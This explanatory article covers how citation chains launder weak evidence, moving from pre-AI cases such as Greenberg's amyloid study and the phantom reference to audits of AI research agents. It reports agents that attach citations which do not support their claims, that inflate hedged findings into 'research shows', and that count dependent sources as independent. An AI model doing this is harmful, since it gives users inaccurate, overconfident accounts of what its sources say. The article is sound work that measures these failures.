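# How AI research tools can make weak evidence look well supported

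## What a citation chain is and how an AI research tool extends one

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Vendors often call the product "deep research". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer one, and people use them for literature reviews, market surveys and other work that once took days of reading. The citations are a large part of the appeal. OpenAI promises "citations or source links so you can verify the information" in its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

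A citation can make a claim look better supported than it is. An AI research tool may take a number from a company blog, drop the caveats and attach a link. The next writer may then cite the tool's report as though someone had checked the number. Writers were passing on unchecked claims this way long before AI. John Q's *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025) mentions the advice to drink eight glasses of water a day, whose trail of references leads back to a source that does not support it.

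A citation chain is a series of documents in which each cites an earlier one for the same claim. The chain's root evidence, if it has any, is the original data or observation, and the later documents only repeat what came from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute over whether a person's word can generate knowledge or only transmit it, but on either view, repeating a survey's findings adds no data to the survey. The claim can still look more authoritative with each repetition, even if nobody in the chain lies. Evidence laundering is the apparent authority that a weakly supported claim gains by passing through citations with no new evidence added.

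### What a citation promises

People cite for many reasons, some of which have little to do with supporting an argument (Carrascal, 2014), but most readers take a reference to mean support. In *The academic practice of citation*, Wong (2016) proposes that citing is mainly about backing one's ideas with evidence and sharing resources, and adds that the wording of a citation can show how strong the claim is. For example, "Smith suggests" signals a weaker claim than "Smith proves", though both may carry the same footnote.

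The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes guidance that many medical journals follow. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, it says authors are responsible for accurate references and should be able to attest that each one supports the statement it accompanies. It also asks authors to cite original research directly where they can, because review articles do not always reflect the original work accurately. When an AI research agent attaches a reference, no person has yet attested that it supports the statement, so ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes the human author responsible for citing appropriate sources.

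A reader who sees a footnoted sentence assumes that the cited work exists, supports the sentence, and gives a good reason to believe it. When a sentence has several references, the reader also assumes that each is a separate reason to believe it. Any one of these four assumptions can be wrong on its own.

An invented reference cites a work that does not exist, but it usually looks plausible because each part looks right alone. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the typical construction, in which surnames common in the field are recombined into an author list that belongs to no paper, or a respectable journal is paired with a title it never published. A reader who searches for the title can often discover within a minute that the work does not exist.

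An unsupported citation takes longer to discover than an invented one, because the cited work is real and often on the right topic but does not support the claim. Researchers call both faults "hallucination", which causes confusion. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents, separates them into "statement hallucination" (the text departs from a real source) and "citation hallucination" (the reference is fabricated). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes failures of faithfulness from failures of existence. To interpret a count of "hallucinated citations", readers need to know which fault the researchers counted.

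A report can also present a weak source as strong. A weak source is one whose method, or whose distance from the root evidence, gives little reason to believe the claim. Citing one is acceptable if the wording lets readers judge roughly how much to trust it, as "a vendor's survey of its own customers found" does. Writing "studies show" with the same footnote misleads readers, even when the citation is literally accurate.

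Dependent sources rest on the same root evidence, so they do not confirm one another. Three newspapers that reprint one press release amount to one source, and a reader who counts them as three will be more confident than the evidence allows. The same problem arises when a medical study is published twice. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* objects to duplicate publication partly because readers may count the same data twice or give a single study too much weight.

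A document's format is only a rough guide to its quality. Peer review is the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts, usually from outside the journal's staff. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before any such review. A secondary source reports or discusses evidence that someone else gathered. A preprint can still be sound, and a journal article can be weak. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) acknowledges that the actual value of peer review is widely debated, and warns of pseudo-journals that advertise peer review but don't carry it out.

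A paper can also be a strong source for one claim and a weak source for another. For example, a preprint may report a careful original experiment but repeat a number from a blog in its introduction.

### An invented example: the vendor survey

The following case is invented. A software vendor surveys 120 of its own customers, and 72 of them say that its tool "may have" saved time. A blogger works out that 72 is 60% of 120 and writes that 60% of firms save time. A preprint cites the blog for this figure in its introduction. A research agent finds the preprint and writes in its report that "research shows that 60% of firms save time". A later report cites the blog, the preprint and the AI report as three separate sources.

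| Document | The claim at this point | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor survey | 72 of 120 customers say the tool "may have" saved time | Nothing yet: this is the root evidence |
| Blog | 60% of firms save time | The sample, the question wording and the customers' hedge |
| Preprint | 60% of firms save time, with the blog as source | Any mention of a survey |
| AI report | "Research shows" that 60% of firms save time | The blog, and with it the last visible reason for doubt |
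| Later report | Three sources agree that 60% of firms save time | Independence: all three rest on the same 72 answers |

The blogger introduces most of the distortion. One company's customers don't represent firms in general well, if only because those who disliked the tool may have stopped being customers. The vendor asked for opinions about one product and didn't measure how long anyone's work took. "May have" also allows for no saving at all, so the survey could have produced the same result even if the tool had saved nobody any time. Following ICMJE's rules for authors would have prevented much of this. Those rules are to give absolute numbers along with percentages, comment on how representative the sample is, and avoid unqualified conclusions. Writing "72 of one vendor's 120 surveyed customers", for example, would have made it clear that the figure didn't describe firms in general.

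After the blog, the number stays the same but looks more credible at each step. The preprint adds no data, but it puts the claim in something that looks like a scientific paper. The agent's phrase "research shows" is an example of certainty inflation, which means restating a finding with more confidence than its source expressed. The last document in the chain then uses the agent's report as evidence in its own right, although ICMJE does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

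Every source cited in this chain exists. If the blogger linked to the survey, that link is an unsupported citation, because the survey does not show that 60% of firms save time. Every later citation is accurate in the narrow sense, because the blog contains the sentence the preprint cites it for, and the preprint contains the figure the agent repeats. A checker who opened each cited page and looked for the 60% would therefore approve every link after the first. The later errors are presenting a weak source as research and counting dependent sources as three separate ones. To detect either error, the checker has to find out where the cited page got its number.

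### Where the faults enter a research agent's work

Research agents depend on retrieval, in which software fetches text from outside the AI model and gives it to the model to use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* contrasts older systems, which fetch the passages most similar to the question and use them to answer it, with its own agent, which searches in several rounds and adapts to what it finds. The work usually passes through several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator plans, readers extract passages, an aggregator merges them and a writer produces the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) likens the process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and its citations can get corrupted on the way.

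The agent begins by splitting the question into narrower tasks. Given a question about whether AI tools help businesses, it might send one subagent to find the share of firms that save time. If no good figure exists, a subagent that has to return one may settle for the blog's. Overlapping tasks can also produce findings that aren't independent. Anthropic's engineers found that vague instructions led subagents to run the same searches, and when two subagents return the same number, it can look like two confirmations. Some systems, including one by Hirsch and colleagues, plan the report before any search, so the agent may later have to fill a heading even if it finds little evidence for it.

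The agent then runs a search and gets back a ranked list in which each entry has a title, an address and a short snippet of text, as *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes. A high rank doesn't mean the evidence is good. If many sites have copied a catchy figure, their pages can fill the top of the list while the vendor's survey sits far below them. The agent can therefore receive weak and dependent sources before it has read any pages.

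The agent then chooses which pages to open. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions consistently picked pages built to rank well in search over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. The company says that adding guidance on source quality to the agent's instructions helped. The agent can't open some other good sources because the site charges for access or blocks automated visitors. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, warn that paywalls may bias these tools towards free sources. They also saw tools paraphrase existing reviews when they should have used the original study. Sometimes the agent opens no pages and works only from two-line search snippets, which have little room for details such as sample size. Yu and colleagues call this "surface-level skimming".

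The agent extracts passages or writes notes from each page it opens. Even an exact copy can lead to an unsupported citation because, as Hirsch and colleagues point out, cutting a passage out of a page can remove context that it needs. Suppose the vendor prints the 60% in a headline and explains two paragraphs later that it asked only its own customers. An agent that keeps only the headline has an exact quotation from a real page, but the page as a whole does not support the claim. When the agent writes notes in its own words, it may also add something that was never on the page.

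Drafting combines the notes. Câmara and colleagues tag each passage with a code computed from the web address of its source, and their aggregator merges overlapping passages from the same source. This keeps one page from being counted twice, but the survey can still be counted twice because the blog and the preprint that rest on it have different addresses and therefore different codes. The aggregator is also meant to discard weak evidence and point out conflicts, but the blog and the preprint agree, so there is no conflict to find. To trace both to the survey, an agent would have to follow the preprint's reference back to the blog and then check where the blogger got the figure.

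The wording can also become stronger during drafting, as when "a blog reports" becomes "research shows". If the plan calls for a paragraph that the notes don't cover, the model may write it from what it learned in training, which Yu and colleagues call "synthesis hallucination". A sentence written that way has no source, and any citation added later probably won't support it.

The last step is to attach the citations, and systems do this differently. The system of Câmara and colleagues keeps the codes with the passages and turns them into a bibliography at the end. Anthropic has a separate agent go through the finished report and the source documents to find where citations belong. Codes can get lost or end up on the wrong sentence as notes are passed along, and Hirsch and colleagues describe statistics that were copied word for word into the final report with a citation that had never supported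 them. An agent that adds citations afterwards has to find support for sentences that already exist, and it may accept a page that merely covers the same subject.

The model can also introduce invented references at this point if it writes a title or an address from memory instead of copying it from its records. Software can catch many of them by comparing each cited address with the log of pages the agent retrieved, as Hirsch and colleagues do in their evaluation. The 60% figure would pass this check because the agent did retrieve the preprint. Once the user posts the finished report online, search engines can return it too, and the next agent to look for the share of firms that save time may find three pages with the same figure where the first agent could have found two.

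## How repeated citation created false authority before AI

Researchers were calling evidence laundering the Woozle effect decades before AI agents began writing reports. The name comes from a Winnie-the-Pooh story in which Pooh and Piglet follow their own footprints in a circle through the snow, believing they are tracking a growing number of animals. Beverly Houghton applied it to research in 1979, when she criticised writers on domestic violence for basing their picture of the typical batterer on almost no literature.

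One of the most damaging examples is a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. It reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Later authors cited it as evidence that opioids were safe for patients in general, although it had no data on people who took the drugs at home. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites a 2017 count of over 600 citations to the letter. Fewer than 20% of the citing publications acknowledged the original context. The letter was real, and most of its readers could have checked it in a minute.

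A citation chain can also loop back to where it started. Someone adds an unsourced statement to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source. This is called citogenesis, after a 2011 xkcd comic by Randall Munroe. In 2008, for example, a student edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a raccoon-like mammal, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Several British newspapers picked up the name, and it later appeared in books from two university presses, so anyone who looked it up could then find respectable sources.

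### One medical claim, mapped in full

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the citations behind one medical claim to show how a whole research field comes to believe something. The claim concerns beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, also produce this protein and are injured by it. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

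Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 242 papers that discussed beta amyloid or its precursors in this disease. He collected every statement about the claim and the references given for each one. He classed 636 of the 675 citations as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. He then counted citation paths, the routes a reader could take through the literature by following references from one paper to the next. He found 220,553 paths that supported the claim and 28 that were critical of it.

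Greenberg identified the papers with the most authority using an algorithm that rates each paper by the pattern of citations around it, much as many search engines rate web pages. The ten highest-rated papers all supported the claim, but only four contained original data on it. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None gave a count of affected muscle fibres, and the chemical tests they used could not clearly distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor protein.

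Six other papers had original data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also produced some of the critical ones. Its researchers never cited one of these for its conflicting data, although they cited other original-data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

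Citation bias is hard to detect because it consists of missing references, so checking the references a paper does include won't reveal it. To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement was accompanied by citations to the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too.

He calls the second distortion amplification, which happens when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Most of this amplification came through review articles. Of all the citation paths, 63% passed through one review, and 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, while supportive paths rose 777-fold.

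Greenberg also found what he calls invention, meaning invented facts rather than invented references. One early paper proposed that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits appear before other damage. Across the literature, authors supported this idea about timing with 37 citations, nine of which led to papers with no statement about timing. Some authors also cited short conference abstracts as though they were full papers, which made the claims look peer reviewed.

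Some authors also changed the meaning of a paper they cited. One team had found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight. He suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view because this benefits them more than acting on what they know themselves. Repeating an accepted claim makes a paper easier to publish and a proposal easier to fund. Many authors may also never have seen the critical data, since no review article mentioned them.

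The study has limits. Greenberg did not test experimentally whether the claim is true. He also chose a claim that mattered in his own specialty, so his results don't show how common such cases are. He measured authority from citation patterns and did not ask researchers what they believed. Sorting statements into supportive and critical takes judgement, though a second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. The imbalance is so large that reclassifying a few papers would hardly change it.

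### Why citation paths outrun evidence

A small invented network shows how a few hundred citations can produce so many paths. Suppose one study is the root evidence for a claim, and three papers cite it. Three more layers of three papers follow, and each paper in them cites all three papers in the layer below. The bottom layer makes 3 citations and each of the other layers makes 9, for a total of 30.

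A reader starting in the top layer has 3 papers to choose from there and in each of the next three layers, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths, all leading to the same study. In general, a network with L layers of w papers has w + (L − 1)w² citations and w^L paths from the top layer to the study. A fifth layer would add only 9 citations but raise the number of paths to that study from 81 to 243.

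Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a repeated report should count. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance of being true before anyone reads a report on it. Suppose also that a supportive report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after one supportive report, which are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

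If four more reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3 again. Together, the five reports multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, which gives odds of 243 to 9, or 27 to 1. If the four are only copies, they leave the odds unchanged. A writer who repeats a report without checking it would have repeated it whether the claim was true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.

| Supportive reports | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all copy the first |
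|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |

A reader who mistakes five copies for five independent reports will be almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

Many real cases fall between the two columns. A writer who checks a claim before repeating it adds some information. If such writers repeat 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a single repetition would raise the 25% to 33%. Reports by different people, however, are not always independent. Two laboratories that use the same faulty chemical test can make the same error, and each result then adds less than it appears to. The four supportive papers in Greenberg's network shared a laboratory and probably some of their data, so they should count for more than one report but much less than four.

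### What a claim loses along a chain

Repetition can change a claim as well as make it look better supported. If each step in a citation chain preserves the claim with probability p, then k steps preserve it with probability p^k. At 80% per step, a claim has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting through four steps intact. The formula describes only how accurately a claim is copied, and a false claim can be copied accurately at every step.

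The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that 80% of claims are so simple that nobody gets them wrong, while the other 20% are so subtle that the first person to restate them always does. The first step still restates 80% of claims correctly on average, but 80% are also still correct after four steps, because the claims restated correctly at the first step were the simple ones.

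The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If each step has a 20% chance of correcting a distorted claim, 56% of claims are accurate after four steps instead of 41%. An author who checks the original evidence can correct all the earlier distortions at once.

In real citations, errors at one step are related to errors at the next. Chen and colleagues used software to score how closely 13 million citing sentences matched the most similar finding in the cited paper, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. They then took about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a paper that had already cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low.

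A drop of 0.06 on a five-point scale is small, but the comparison leaves out papers that cite only the intermediary, which might well show larger losses. The score also measures overall similarity, so a low score can reflect a fair generalisation as well as a mistake. An intermediary's score may be linked to the next paper's score because authors copy the intermediary's wording, or because some findings are harder for anyone to restate. In either case, p^k would be a rough first estimate at best.

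Repeated errors are more direct evidence that authors copy citations from one another. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2005) describes an earlier study by Broadus of a well-known book that misquoted a paper's title in its references. Of 148 papers that cited both the book and that paper, 34 (23%) repeated the error. From the way such misprints spread in physics, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that authors copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. That estimate depends on their model, and it doesn't mean that authors left that share of the papers unread, since someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another list.

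### How new studies can establish a false claim

A false claim can also become accepted without copying. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model in which researchers repeatedly test a single claim, and every published result comes from a new experiment. Each published result raises or lowers the community's belief in the claim, until belief is high enough for people to treat the claim as fact or low enough for them to drop it. False claims can be accepted as fact because positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones, which is known as publication bias.

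If researchers test a false claim 1,000 times with a false positive rate of 5%, 50 tests will support the claim by chance and 950 will not. If journals publish all 50 positive results but only 10% of the negative ones, the literature will contain 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones. About 34% of the papers will then support the false claim, compared with 5% if journals published every result. In symbols, the positive share is α / (α + (1 − α)ρ), where α is the false positive rate and ρ is the share of negative results that get published.

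Even with two negative papers for every positive one, a reader can become more confident in a false claim, because a positive result counts for much more than a negative one. Suppose the experiments miss a true effect 40% of the time and find a false one 5% of the time. A positive result is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (60% against 5%), so a reader who doesn't know about the missing papers multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% against 95%). One positive and two negative papers together multiply the odds by 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 2.1, so on average the reader becomes more confident in the false claim as more papers appear.

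If journals publish 20% of the negative results, only about one paper in five is positive, and belief falls instead. This agrees with the model by Nissen and colleagues. With these error rates, and with 99.9% belief required before a claim counted as fact, they found that a false claim was likely to be accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The real rate for negative results can be lower. The researchers cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Another five negative studies were published with a positive spin.

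Asking for more evidence doesn't help if published results push belief the wrong way on average, because a longer series of them makes the wrong conclusion more likely. When Nissen and colleagues raised the false positive rate in their model to 25%, and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published, stricter standards led the community to accept false claims more often. False claims can also become accepted when every negative result is published, if researchers report a 5% false positive rate but the true rate is 25%, for instance because they tried many analyses and reported the best one.

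The same arithmetic applies when anyone selects which studies to cite. In Greenberg's case, the critical papers had been published, but authors cited them so rarely that a reader who relied on the reviews would have seen a skewed sample. A report that omits negative findings also gives its readers a skewed sample, even if its references are accurate.

The model leaves out several things that protect real science. Researchers may lose interest in a claim before it becomes accepted. Once most people believe a claim, negative results are surprising and may become easier to publish, and adding this to the model greatly reduced the number of false facts. Accepted facts also have to fit with one another, so a false one eventually causes contradictions that researchers have to resolve. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies,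 and exclude well-tested findings such as human-caused climate change.

Even published corrections can be slow to take effect, though. In *Are referencing errors undermining our scholarship and credibility?*, Harzing (2016) describes her attempts to correct a popular business claim that employees sent to work abroad have a high failure rate. In 1995 she argued that the claim had almost no empirical basis and came from massive misquotation of three articles, but academics kept repeating it. She then wrote a second article, using the case to illustrate 12 rules for citing, including not copying other people's references. More than a dozen journals rejected that article without review before one accepted it.

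### The article that never existed

Some citation chains lead back to no evidence. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, was reading a journal's instructions for authors when he noticed a reference to an article from 2000 called "The art of writing a scientific article". The first author's name nearly matched a former colleague's, so he tried to find the article. He couldn't, because the publisher, Elsevier, had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found that 398 publications in the Web of Science, a large citation database, had cited it.

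Nearly 90% of the citing publications were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings. Harzing found the likely explanation in a conference's template for authors, which included the phantom article in its sample reference list. Some authors had apparently filled in their own text and forgotten to delete the sample references. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to give a non-existent article more citations than most real articles get.

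Some papers cited the phantom reference as support for specific statements, which leftover template text doesn't explain. Harzing and Kroonenberg could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that listed it, and eight of these used it to support a specific statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing repeated the search two years later in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), and by then the phantom had more than 500 citations. She found 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 that listed it and could read 11 of them. Again, eight used it to support unrelated statements, in fields from corrosion science to pattern recognition.

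Harzing suspects that numbered references are partly to blame. An author or editor who sees only "[1]" in the text has no reminder of what the first reference is, and a fault in the typesetting software could have shifted the numbers. Whatever the cause, hundreds of papers cited a reference that nobody could have read, and their authors and editors didn't catch it. This happened years before language models began inventing references that spread in the same way. This case is little help in estimating how often authors invent sources on purpose, since nearly all of these citations seem to have been accidents.

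### How often people misquote their sources

FJ Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the reference numbers in medical articles may be only "the trappings of credibility", and that the sources may be misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary (quoted in Mogull, 2017, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*). Researchers have since measured how often medical authors misquote, and their results give a baseline for judging AI tools.

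Baethge and Jergas (2025) estimate that 16.9% of quotations in medical texts are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). A "quotation" here is any claim attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks. Their estimate, the most recent large one, comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared a total of about 32,000 quotations with the sources cited for them.

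About half of the errors are serious. In 8.0% of quotations, the source does not support the claim at all or is badly misrepresented. In one example, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of quotations contain minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the original study described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas also estimate that 5.3% of quotations cite a secondary source, such as a review, instead of the original study, and they include these in the total.

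Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the same researchers had estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The drop to 16.9% comes mostly from a change in method. Some of the original studies had counted references instead of individual quotations, which can inflate the error rate because authors often cite one reference several times. For the new analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations. When they applied the same method to the 28 older studies, the earlier figure fell to 17.0%. They found no sign of improvement over the roughly 40 years the studies cover.

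Peoples, Østbye and Yan (2023) still use the 25% figure in *Burden of proof*, where they write that up to 25% of citations in the general scientific literature are inaccurate. Without "up to", readers would mistake the top of a range for an average. They propose that journals require authors to sign a statement on the integrity of the literature they cite, similar to existing conflict-of-interest declarations. Evidence from outside medicine is more limited but similar. Chen and colleagues cite a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, in which about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research entirely.

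Error rates also vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journal prestige explained only about 7.5% of the variation. Most of the studies looked at original research articles in peer-reviewed journals, so the average may not hold for the business reports and literature summaries that people now ask AI tools to write. The error rate measured for the same text also depends on whether the auditor accepts secondary sources and whether they count references or claims.

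Subject to those cautions, if 83.1% of human quotations are accurate, the chain formula gives a claim about a 48% chance of passing through four steps without any error, or about 72% if only major errors count. Even careful professional literature therefore loses considerable accuracy over a few steps. A fair test of an AI tool compares it with the human error rate of about one in six, or one in twelve for serious errors, rather than with zero. The quotations in the meta-analysis date from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected.

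## Audits of whether AI research reports are supported by their citations

Researchers audit AI reports much as others had checked medical articles, by comparing each claim with the source cited for it. The auditor splits the report into separate claims, notes which citation belongs to each, then fetches every cited page and judges whether it supports the claim. One report can contain more than a hundred citations, so software carries out most of these steps. A language model usually judges whether the pages support the claims, and researchers compare a sample of its judgments with people's.

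Small choices by auditors can change an audit's result. Suppose a paragraph makes four claims, one per sentence, and has a single link at the end. An auditor could check the linked page against only the last claim or against all four, and the page may support only one of them. Auditors also have to decide whether a page behind a paywall counts as a failure, and how to score a claim that the page neither confirms nor contradicts.

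This kind of audit can catch invented references and citations that don't support the report's claims. It doesn't test whether the cited page is reliable, so the blogger's 60% figure would pass.

### Working links, missing facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited 14 language models, of which 11 were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and three were open models that anyone can download. Each worked as a research agent with web search, under instructions that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The paper describes 130 research queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30 (such as 83.3% or 96.7%), which fits 30 queries per model better than 130.

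Ordinary software, not a model, picked out the links and sentences. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software also assigned it to the uncited sentences before it. Each pair of sentence and link then went through three tests:

- **Does the link work?** A missing page, a paywall or a site that blocks automated visitors counts as a failure.
- **Is the page relevant?** A model judges whether the page, cut to 5,000 characters, is about the same topic as the claim.
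- **Does the page support the facts?** A model checks the specific facts, numbers and dates. The claim passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

For the 11 commercial models, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of claims passed the fact check. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. All of its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims. A user who clicked a few links to check that they worked and looked relevant would find nothing wrong. The open models often failed earlier, producing a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of queries.

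Claude Opus 4.5 scored best, but 23% of its claims still failed the fact check. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical texts contain an error and 8.0% a serious one. The comparison is rough because people judged the quotations in the medical studies and the texts were of a different kind. But most of the commercial models failed on 40–60% of claims, and differences in method would have to be very large to explain that gap.

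Onweller and colleagues also noticed that, across companies, models that gave more citations tended to be less accurate. Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra citations caused the errors. To test that, the researchers varied how much a single model searched.

### What happens when an agent searches more

Citation-accuracy decay is a fall in the share of supported claims as a search, report or citation chain grows longer. The main evidence for it in AI agents is a test in which Onweller and colleagues capped the number of tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) at seven levels. They repeated the fact check at each level for two models.

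| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the average drop in accuracy as "approximately 42%", which readers could mistake for a relative fall. GPT-5.4 fell by 61.9 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22.1, a mean of 42.0 points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial accuracy (61.9 ÷ 78.6) and Claude lost 28% (22.1 ÷ 80.0), a mean of 53%. Average accuracy dropped from 79% to 37%, whereas a 42% relative fall would have left it at 46%. Both averages also hide the large difference between the two models' losses.

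More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest came between 100 and 150, while Claude declined gradually and almost levelled off after 50. For both models, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant to the subject at every number of calls.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. An agent with more passages to combine has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong page. The test doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches longer may write a more detailed report, and a page is less likely to support a precise figure than a general statement. In that case the extra detail would lower the score, even if the agent attached facts to the wrong page no more often.

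Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation for the decline. Suppose the judge passes 90% of supported claims and wrongly passes 10% of unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is s, the measured share will be 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), or 0.1 + 0.8s. GPT-5.4's measured scores of 78.6% and 16.7% would then correspond to true shares of about 86% and 8%. Constant error rates therefore make a decline look smaller than it is. To produce a false decline, the judge would have to become stricter as searches got deeper. That could happen if, for example, deeper searches led to longer pages in which the judge missed more facts.

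Sample size is a bigger worry, because the paper doesn't report how many citations were judged at each level or give any margin of error. The percentages could come from quite small samples, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 11 out of 19 is 57.9%. Claude's steady decline over seven levels is unlikely to be pure chance, but any single figure in the table could be several points off. Two models are also too few to show how agents in general behave.

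A claim can also fail the fact check and still be true, because its support may be on another page. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using chats donated by 613 people and controlled tests of the companies' models. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in a page that the system had retrieved but never cited.

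Researchers at PwC, a consultancy, ran the search-depth test and present their own framework as a safeguard against the problem they describe, which gives them some interest in finding a serious problem. They tested publicly available models, so other researchers can repeat the work.

Other evidence suggests that searching more helps. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of how well agents find and combine scientific information, systems that ran more searches gave more accurate answers. But this is a comparison between different systems, and the better ones may simply search more. Both results can be right, since a longer search could help an agent find the answer but make it worse at recording which page each fact came from.

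### Accurate citations and missing ones

A report that cites very little can have accurate citations and still leave most of its claims unsupported. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both citation accuracy and unsupported claims. It tested nine public search and research tools in August 2025 with 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in various fields.

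For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites. The second marks which sources actually support it, whether or not the statement cites them. Citation accuracy is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number marked in the first. Citation thoroughness divides the same number by the number marked in the second. In the paper's example, the first grid has seven marked cells, the second has ten, and four are marked in both, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

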